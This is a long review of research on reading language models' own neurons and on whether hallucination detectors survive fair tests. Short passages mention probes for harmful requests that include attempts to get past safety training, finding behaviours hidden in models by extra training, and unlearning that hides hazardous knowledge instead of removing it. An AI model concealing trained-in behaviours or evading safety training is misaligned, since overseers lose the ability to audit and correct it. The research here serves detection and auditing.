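Many criticisms of interpretability concern sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which translate a network into new units before anyone tries to explain it. Researchers built these tools because they thought the network's own neurons were unreadable. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that this belief was largely mistaken. If they are right, researchers can explain a model using its own neurons, without having to check whether a second network translated them correctly.

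### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introduction, *what are polysemantic neurons*, gives the usual interpretation that cats and cars share no underlying feature and the neuron just happens to respond to both.

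*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one possible explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, "cat" in the direction (0.7, 0.7) and "car" in the direction (0.7, −0.7). The first neuron responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles and the layer has as many neurons as features, so superposition isn't needed to store them. A neuron with several meanings is therefore weak evidence that a network has more features than neurons.

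Neurons in language models looked even less readable than those in image models. Cammarata recalls two audits from 2023. In one, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The other, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started, explained neurons automatically and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

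*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than those based on principal components.

### What learned features cost

Sparse autoencoders offered a way around the problem, but their reconstructions lose information that the model needs. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the residual stream at one layer is replaced with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

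Bushnaq thinks many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a linear scale. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and each further improvement takes more compute than the last. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes much more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the claim seemed true, though loss is hard to convert into compute. He guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

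In March 2025, Nanda's team published negative results from a practical test. It trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tried them on unfamiliar kinds of request, including attempts to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe on all the activations did almost perfectly. A probe limited to about 20 autoencoder features fit the training examples but did worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made autoencoder research a lower priority.

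The result was disappointing because readable features should have had an advantage. If one feature had stood for "harmful intent", a probe that used it should have worked better on new wording than a probe that could use any coincidence in the data. The test suggests that the features left out part of what the model represented about harm, though it doesn't show that they were meaningless.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

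Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the essay's interpretations of both its main examples were wrong.

The Chinese journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how the mistake could have happened. Researchers used to study such neurons by having a program adjust an image to maximize a neuron's activation. InceptionV1's training images contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tended to appear in these synthetic images, even when the neuron was detecting something else. Cammarata's newer method keeps the activations produced by synthetic images close to those produced by real photographs. It also looks for images that minimize the neuron's activation.

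By this method, the neuron appears to detect V shapes. The pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame, the fronts of cars and the spray from fireboats all raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it.

The other example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. If the network had been storing the car feature across dog neurons, later neurons should have recovered it from that combination, but Cammarata reports that none do. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure to be an example of superposition.

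The new account of the dog neurons is better supported, because Goodfire's automated agents traced signals through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. But "V shape" is so loose a category that a determined observer might find something like it in many odd mixtures of images. The account would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the neuron's response to images that nobody had used to choose the label, such as an open book standing on end.

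Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. According to 高, researchers had once estimated that people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata found 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the improved version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. A smaller network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger network has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

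In the most extreme test, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Each of the 10 neurons covered a broader but coherent category. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. The superposition hypothesis seems to predict instead that unrelated features would share the remaining neurons.

This is a weaker test of superposition than it appears, because sharing neurons does little harm only when the features rarely occur together, and curves and circles appear in almost every photograph. A network with ten neurons might merge or drop such features rather than represent them with shared neurons. Rare and specific features, such as facts about individual people, would be a better test.

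### How one neuron comes to cover several things

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes, during training, to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

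In a longer example from images, a neuron that detects yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, round things, and dogs standing in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

The difference affects how researchers should study a network. Under superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher who knows one thing a neuron responds to can infer very little about the others. Under recursive generalization, a series of small steps connects the things a neuron responds to, and a researcher can look for those steps in copies of the model saved during training. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, tracked the least readable neurons available, and found that their responses had spread to related things in reasonable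 ways.

Other researchers can use the saved copies to check the order in which a neuron acquired its responses. This check is important because almost any two concepts can be connected by a long enough chain of associations. But even if the history is correct, the neuron still has several meanings, so someone who sees it active in the middle of an answer has to work out from the context whether it is responding to a sound, a word or a phrase.

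### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Poles matter because many current models use a kind of neuron called SwiGLU, which calculates two weighted sums from the residual stream, a "gate" g and an "up" value u, and combines them:

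activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e^(−g))

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.7 |

The activation is large only when the gate is open, meaning that g is well above zero, and its sign then depends on u. The activation scales the neuron's output weights, so positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions. These two poles can also occur on quite different text, which is why Cammarata counts them separately.

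The share of readable neurons is therefore lower than the share of readable poles. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole. Even those neurons could have two different jobs, one per pole.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the *Titanic*, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. If the auditor counts only activations of at least half the maximum, the neuron counts as responding to one subject. If the cutoff is a fifth of the maximum, it counts as responding to two or three, depending on whether the auditor treats ships and steam engines as one subject. A cutoff based on percentiles could give another answer,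 because it depends on how often the neuron is active as well as how strongly.

Imperfect tools can also make a neuron appear to have meanings it doesn't have. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". The audit tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed the connection. When Cammarata examined smaller sets of neurons closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

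Cammarata warns against putting too much weight on any single score, and the same caution applies to the rise from 1.7% in 2023 to 90%. That rise reflects newer models, better tools, a different unit of counting and a looser definition of one job, so we can't tell from it how much more readable the neurons themselves have become.

### How many neurons a model needs

Readable labels for a model's strong activations would explain little if the model also depended on thousands of weak ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests whether this is true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called "experts".

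The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but by Bushnaq's reasoning a small rise in a strong model's loss can be equivalent to undoing a good deal of training. They also restored reasoning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, where g and u are both below zero, as in the last row of the table above. Loss on ordinary text evidently doesn't capture everything that removing weak activations does to a model.

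*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured the fewest neurons it could keep per token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. The table shows the results for the dense models, which use every neuron for every token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
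|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed still rises steeply, to 286,000 in the largest model. Even if every neuron's label were correct, a person could not read that many for every token.

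For comparison, Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token. The models are different and the transcoder's copy was much less accurate, so the numbers don't measure the same thing. Still, the gap shows why researchers might accept a learned dictionary's errors to get a much shorter description.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on what it leaves out. Tigges and colleagues did not touch the "shared expert", which processes every token. Once the count includes its neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

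A router can also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If it sends an expert mostly tokens of one kind, that expert's neurons will be strongly active on only a few different tokens. When inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

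### Predicting when a neuron is active

Goodfire's stronger evidence is a test of whether a description of a neuron predicts what it does. Tigges and colleagues first traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these connections into "modes", one for each function the neuron serves. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

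AI agents experimented on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A separate model then used the description in three tests:

- It predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put in the estimates for its strong activations, they undid 73% of the damage that could be undone this way.
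- It wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy because random passages seldom have anything to do with Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the American West" might score well. A choice between passages about Colorado and Utah would show whether the description was precise. The second test is more demanding because it depends on what the neuron does in the model. The model's estimates undo 73% of the damage that perfect estimates would undo. The third test is good evidence that a description generalizes, since the text is new.

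These successes mainly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 percentiles, and that descriptions become less precise as activations weaken. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can respond to many kinds of text and still affect the model's output in the same way each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore studies both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. It interprets each neuron's output weights using a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words.

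One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B raises the probability of "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is the same in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look like an arbitrary mixture of computer security and the Bible. An earlier automatic description of what activates this neuron didn't mention "John".

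Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Their measure differs from Cammarata's. The "John" neuron has one output concept, although an auditor who looked only at the text that activates it might conclude that it has two unrelated functions. The 1% figure also counts cases rather than neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

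They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers a separate objection to interpreting neurons, that each layer might represent a concept differently. If it did, a label for a neuron's output in layer 10 would reveal little about how layer 20 uses it.

Facts are harder to locate. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so no single neuron stores Einstein's birthday, for example. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. They think a model recalls a fact by several readable routes at once, which would explain why blocking one often has little effect.

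Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, which all read from and write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers per token. Linsefors argues that if features also overlapped in the neurons, the interference would cause too much noise, and the burden of correcting it would probably outweigh the benefit. If this is right, both sides of the dispute may be partly correct. Researchers could read neurons directly but would still need probes or learned features to interpret the residual stream, which most hallucination detectors use.

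### From readable neurons to an explained answer

An attribution graph built from neurons needs no error terms, which are one of the main gaps in attribution graphs, because the neurons' contributions add up exactly to what the feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. Researchers may not understand some of the neurons, but they can still trace what activated them.

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, showed in November 2025 that such graphs can be small. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys". For questions like the one about Dallas, small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. The size of these graphs is a much better guide to the work of explaining one answer than the 286,000 neurons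 that Gemma 3 needs per token, since most of those are unrelated to the question.

However, researchers already know the steps involved in tasks about grammar and state capitals. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that its value depends on which texts the researchers used. The purpose of interpretability is to explain and predict behaviour that surprises people, so a good explanation should tell them more than they could learn by reading the prompt. testingthewaters would like tests on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt, as well as on gibberish, system prompts and malicious requests.

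Anthropic's transcoder failed on a request for password-stealing software written in scrambled spelling. A graph of neurons would have no error terms for that request, but labels that agents wrote from ordinary text might not describe what the neurons do with scrambled words.

Shone and Dunlap have used neurons to study some less predictable behaviour. Neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in models through extra training. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the pair tested, which are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. These results are useful, but they mostly come from comparing a model before and after extra training, and they don't explain how a model works through a long problem.

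Even perfect labels for every neuron would not explain attention, which Anthropic's transcoder graphs also leave unexplained. This matters when a model answers from a supplied document. If it reports a company's profit as $3 million, a readable neuron might show that the model was representing a profit figure, but researchers would have to study attention to find out whether the figure came from the right sentence.

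A readable neuron can also contribute to a false answer while doing what its label describes. Suppose one neuron makes "Chicago" a more likely answer whenever a prompt mentions Barack Obama and a city. It would help the model answer correctly when asked where Obama taught law, but push it towards an error when asked where he was born. To explain the error, a researcher would have to find out whether the model had neurons that promote "Honolulu" and, if so, why their effect was too weak.

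## Whether detection scores survive fair tests

Most hallucination detectors are supported by their scores, not by whether anyone can interpret the neurons or features behind them. A high score is evidence of an internal signal only if the detector could not have achieved it using simpler cues, such as a difference in style between true and false answers or a type of question that produces most of the errors.

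### A text comparison that scores 0.98

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using twelve open-weight models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It tested all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. On the other eleven models, it tested three or four methods on two of the datasets.

In four of the datasets, by their account, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A detector could then score well by comparing the two texts, whatever the model knows. To measure this shortcut, they built a baseline that uses no activations:

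similarity = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

TF-IDF turns a text into a list of word weights, which are highest for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others. Cosine similarity measures how much two such lists overlap. For example, the reference answer "New York City" and the hallucinated answer "Albany, New York" share two of their three words, so their similarity is 0.67 if every word has the same weight. An answer identical to the reference scores 1.

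The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA, a probe Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, uses one token's activations at one layer. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, uses the differences between four layers. SelfCheckGPT samples ten more answers and looks for contradictions.

| | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text baseline | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
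| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

HaluEval consists of general questions, each with a false answer that ChatGPT wrote. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had Llama answer the questions instead, DRIFT's score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They therefore give no weight to HaluEval and similar datasets, and rely mainly on HaluBench and RAGTruth, which they describe as collections of freely generated answers. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT each averaged about 0.88 across the twelve models. On RAGTruth, they report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They conclude that much of the field's reported progress comes from the way researchers built the datasets, and that most established methods perform near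 chance once that effect is removed.

### Problems with the test itself

The text baseline needs the reference answer, which no detector in a working chatbot would have. Anyone with the reference answer can spot most false answers by comparing words, so the 0.98 doesn't show that false answers can be recognized from their own text. The comparison is fair only when the prompt contains both answers, and researchers can also show a model one answer at a time. A better control would be a classifier trained on the text of the question and the one answer under test.

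DRIFT's drop from 0.96 to 0.62 is more convincing, but it has a second possible cause. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers when instructed to, and they may be cruder than the mistakes a large model makes by itself. *HaluEval* (2023), which introduced the dataset, lists this reliance on ChatGPT as a limitation. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because other tables in the study give DRIFT's score on the original HaluEval answers as 0.91 and 0.64.

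The shortcut can't explain most of the poor results either. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58 even though the shortcut was available.

HaluBench is the study's main evidence that some probes work, but the models under test did not write its answers. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, describe how they assembled its roughly 15,000 items:

- About 10,000 came from HaluEval.
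- Another 4,000 came from four sets of questions about documents. Half of these have the original answer, and half have a version that GPT-4o changed slightly to make it false.
- The remaining 900 came from RAGTruth, whose answers other chatbots had written freely.

If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 items at random, about two-thirds came from the dataset they had decided to disregard. Several of their results fit this. The text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although a diagram in the paper shows it at chance. DRIFT trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, by far its best result on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Their best method did about as well on HaluBench with 20 training examples as with the full training set, which suggests that the difference between the two kinds of answer is large and simple.

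The 0.91 therefore shows that a probe can separate prepared false answers from true ones while a model reads them. Lee and colleagues' average of 0.952 shows much the same, because it also came from prepared answers, partly from TruthfulQA and HaluEval. The criticism does not apply to Obeso and colleagues' 0.87, because their models wrote the long answers themselves.

The claim that no method can work on RAGTruth also has problems. The paper gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57, but its results table includes scores of 0.78 for activation variance and 0.39 for another method, which it doesn't explain. The researchers used only 500 RAGTruth answers, 400 of them for training. If they tested on the other 100, a detector that guessed at random could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, so scores of 0.43 to 0.57 are weak evidence for the claim.

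### Hard questions and wrong answers

A detector can also score well by recognizing hard questions, such as those about obscure people, even if it can't tell right answers to those questions from wrong ones.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, generated ten answers to each question to test whether detectors recognize more than question difficulty. Besides the ordinary AUROC, they calculated one that compares only right and wrong answers to the same question. A detector that recognizes only difficulty would score 0.5 on this measure. They also kept all ten answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split, because a detector that has seen a question in training can get an inflated score.

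The paper's own detector, LOTUS, summarizes the activations of nine middle layers as 896 numbers and trains a classifier on them. Its within-question AUROC was 0.81 to 0.88 across two models and two datasets, close to its ordinary AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA with one of the models, an earlier detector, HARP, fell from an ordinary AUROC of 0.78 to 0.68 within questions, so more of its score than LOTUS's came from recognizing questions.

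This is some of the better evidence that activations carry information about the answer and not only about how well known the subject is. But the measure leaves out questions that a model always gets wrong, and many associated hallucinations, such as "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, may occur on those questions. The labels are also assigned automatically, based on whether an answer's wording or meaning is close enough to a reference, so LOTUS may partly have learned to recognize unusual phrasing.

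### Answers that should follow a document

RAGTruth is the main test of detectors for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. It contains nearly 18,000 responses from six chatbots, and human annotators marked any unsupported words in each.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B's hallucination rates across three tasks. The model hallucinated in 86% of responses that turned structured data into prose, 52% of question-answering responses and 46% of summaries. The paper's one-line rule, which flags every data-to-text response and nothing else, reached an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector based on the model's internals, reached 0.73.

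A detector could learn this rule without anyone noticing, because the data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a structured data format. A linear probe on Llama's activations identified those prompts perfectly. Dubanowska and colleagues removed this shortcut by testing detectors within single tasks. ReDeEP then scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text. Plain linear probes did better, at 0.64 to 0.69, so some signal remained, but not a strong one.

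### Probing a model that only reads

A probe normally uses activations from the model that wrote the answer, but outsiders can't get these for most commercial chatbots. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave the document and the finished answer to a second model, the "observer", and trained a linear probe on the observer's activations at the final full stop.

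They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of hallucinations caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe's F1 was 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries. It was 0.75 on stories with a contradictory ending, such as one in which a man who has been bald for ten years goes for a haircut. Using a larger Gemma model as the observer raised this to 0.84. For comparison, flagging every item in a set where half are false gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

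OpenAI models had written both kinds of sentence on instruction. For the news summaries, they were told to write either a sentence that followed the article or one with a made-up detail. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may contain patterns that natural hallucinations lack.

The probe may also be partly detecting whether a sentence adds anything new. When the researchers pushed Gemma 2 2B along the probe's direction as it wrote summaries, its hallucination rate rose to 86%. Pushing the opposite way left the rate at 35% but made 84% of the summaries repetitive. The lowest-scoring of a million passages of ordinary text were also full of repetition. A novelty detector would do very well on the news summaries, because invented details are always new to the article and faithful sentences repeat something from it. It would do worse on the stories, where a consistent ending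 also adds something new.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) applied the observer method to RAGTruth, which has natural responses and human labels and which Hussain and Kantarcioglu had called unsolved. They averaged the observer's activations over the response's tokens at one middle layer, reduced the result to 512 numbers and fitted a logistic regression. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. Differences between tasks explain only part of this performance, because the probes still scored 0.77 to 0.88 within single tasks. Response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, but comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best probe's score only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.881.

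### Why the results conflict

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | O'Neill and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | AUROC 0.46–0.47 on RAGTruth | F1 0.97–0.99 on news, 0.75–0.84 on stories | AUROC 0.88–0.89 on RAGTruth |
| Who wrote the answers | Other chatbots, freely | OpenAI models, to order | Other chatbots, freely |
| Source of labels | Human annotators | The instructions | Human annotators |
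| Training examples | About 400 | About 800 to 1,600 | 15,090 |
| Layers | 60–85% of the way through, for DRIFT | Best layer for each test, usually middle or late | Just past the middle |

The labels explain why O'Neill and colleagues' news scores are so high, but not why the two RAGTruth results differ. Both RAGTruth studies used human labels for responses that older chatbots had written, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu's models were also observing text they had not written.

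The amount of training data is probably the main reason. For Llama 3.3 70B, DRIFT produces 49,164 numbers per answer but had only about 400 answers to learn from, so it could easily fit coincidental patterns. Rathmayr and colleagues had a similar problem even with far more data. When they used every activation with standard settings, one probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.80 on test data. Reducing the activations to 512 numbers raised the test score to 0.894, and stronger regularization worked just as well.

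The choice of layer matters less. In the later study, using the final layer instead of a middle one lowered the score by 0.05 to 0.08, and using a single token instead of the average over the response lowered it by at least another 0.07. Neither change brought the score down to chance, so small samples and perhaps a different mixture of tasks must explain the rest. Training SAPLMA and DRIFT on all 15,090 responses would settle this.

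### What an observer's activations can show

An observer model receives only text, so its activations can't show whether the chatbot recalled a fact, misread the document or guessed. The observer and its probe form a text classifier. Their success shows that a network reading a document and a claim represents whether the document supports the claim. That is useful for warnings, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot had any internal sign of its own error.

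LettuceDetect, a much smaller, ordinary text classifier that Kovács and Recski had trained on RAGTruth to mark unsupported words, scored 0.864. The best observer probe scored slightly higher, at 0.894, and most of its advantage came from summaries (0.838 against 0.746). Averaging the two detectors' outputs gave 0.924, so they make partly different mistakes.

Reading the activations works better than asking the observer. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same four models whether any part of a response was unsupported, their answers gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. The study tried only one prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap.

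In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues at Pegasi AI (2025) used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as an observer and calculated two kinds of score that come closer to measuring a mechanism. The external context score measures how similar in meaning the answer is to the part of the document that an attention head attends to most. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word, as a sign of how much stored knowledge the layer adds. Hallucinated answers had lower context scores, and higher knowledge scores in later layers.

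A classifier trained on these scores caught 94% of the hallucinations in GPT-4.1 mini's answers about financial reports, but 37% of its warnings were false alarms. When GPT-5 judged the answers directly, it caught only 66% of the hallucinations, but 8% of its warnings were false alarms. Their F1 scores were close, at 75.4% for the classifier and 76.9% for GPT-5. The task is probably harder than these results make it look, because Tan and colleagues discarded the roughly 38% of examples whose labels automatic judges disagreed on.

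### Moving a detector to new data

In practice, a detector will be used on documents and questions that its makers never saw. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP also failed on another dataset, Dolly, scoring 0.50 when they chose its settings on RAGTruth, compared with 0.62 when they chose its settings for Dolly.

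Rathmayr and colleagues had more success. Without further training, their probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Three of the four probes did better on HaluEval's questions than on the RAGTruth questions they had trained for, which suggests that ChatGPT's false answers are easier to detect than natural ones. The poor result on summaries is more worrying, because RAGTruth contains summaries too, so probes evidently can fail to transfer even when two datasets contain nominally the same task.

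O'Neill and colleagues found that a probe trained on one set of news summaries was nearly as accurate on a second set. However, the same model had written the false sentences in both sets from the same instructions, so the probe was tested on new articles but not on a new type of error.

### Moving a detector to a new model

A direction in one model's activations has no particular meaning in another's. When Sharma and colleagues moved LOTUS between Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B without adjustment, its AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.64. They then had both models process the same unlabeled answers and fitted a linear map from one model's features to the other's. With this map, the transferred detectors reached 0.77 to 0.87, which is 0.02 to 0.06 below detectors trained on the new model. The two models therefore seem to represent the relevant information similarly, and a company that changes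 models may not need new labels.

Observer probes avoid most of this problem, because the observer can stay the same when the chatbot changes. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by leaving one of the six chatbots out of the training data at a time. On average this made almost no difference, and they estimated that it might lower detection scores by about 0.02. All six chatbots date from 2023, though, and newer ones may make subtler mistakes.

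Even the meaning of a signal may change between models. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied false citations, where a model attributes a claim to a document that doesn't support it. They had two Llama models write reports from 15 documents and examined the activations at the digit that identifies the cited document. One of their four scores measures whether attention and the feed-forward network push the residual stream in the same direction:

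alignment = cos(what attention adds, what the feed-forward network adds)

Alignment was higher for correct citations than for false ones in the 3B model, but lower in the 8B model. A detector that treated low alignment as a sign of a false citation would therefore work on the 3B model but give backward results on the 8B model.

Dassen and colleagues suggest that attention and the feed-forward layers reinforce each other in the 3B model but contribute different information in the 8B model. The evidence for this reversal is weak. They used all the components of the 3B model, but only the quarter of the 8B model's components that correlated most with the labels. They also tried several ways of summarizing each score across layers, such as its average or slope, and kept whichever predicted best. The 8B result was significant only for the features they had selected for one of three classifiers.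 They might not have found a reversal if they had measured the same layers in the same way in both models.

Dassen and colleagues also found, in both models, that correct citations came with larger changes from the feed-forward layers. This seems to contradict Tan and colleagues' link between stored knowledge and hallucination, but Tan and colleagues measured how far a layer changes the predicted words across a whole sentence, while Dassen and colleagues measured the size of its contribution at one digit. The conflict is still a good reason not to treat "too much stored knowledge" as a general explanation of errors in answers from documents.

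### Accuracy and cost

Internal detectors often beat methods that use only a model's output, but in many of these comparisons only the internal detectors were trained. In Sharma and colleagues' tests on four sets of questions, detectors trained on labeled activations scored 0.68 to 0.93, while semantic entropy, which needs no labels, scored 0.52 to 0.63. Two methods that use activations without labels did little better than semantic entropy, at 0.48 to 0.74. Much of the trained detectors' advantage therefore seems to come from the labels rather than from access to activations alone.

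The conditions also seem to have been unfavourable for semantic entropy, which averaged 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' original tests. Sharma and colleagues generated answers with a method that favours the most probable wordings, but semantic entropy works best when answers vary freely. It also does poorly on prepared answers, because it gives much the same score to a true and a false answer that someone else wrote.

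*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under the same conditions on 17 datasets, including mathematics, code and the use of software tools. It found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable score but didn't reliably improve results. Which detector did well depended on the task and the model. Gathering the evidence, for instance by sampling more answers, often took more computation than scoring it.

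Rathmayr and colleagues' measurements on RAGTruth give a sense of the trade-off for answers based on documents.

| Detector | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, text only | 0.864 | 81 ms |
| Probe on a 3B observer | 0.879 | 60 ms |
| Probe on a 14B observer | 0.894 | 198 ms |
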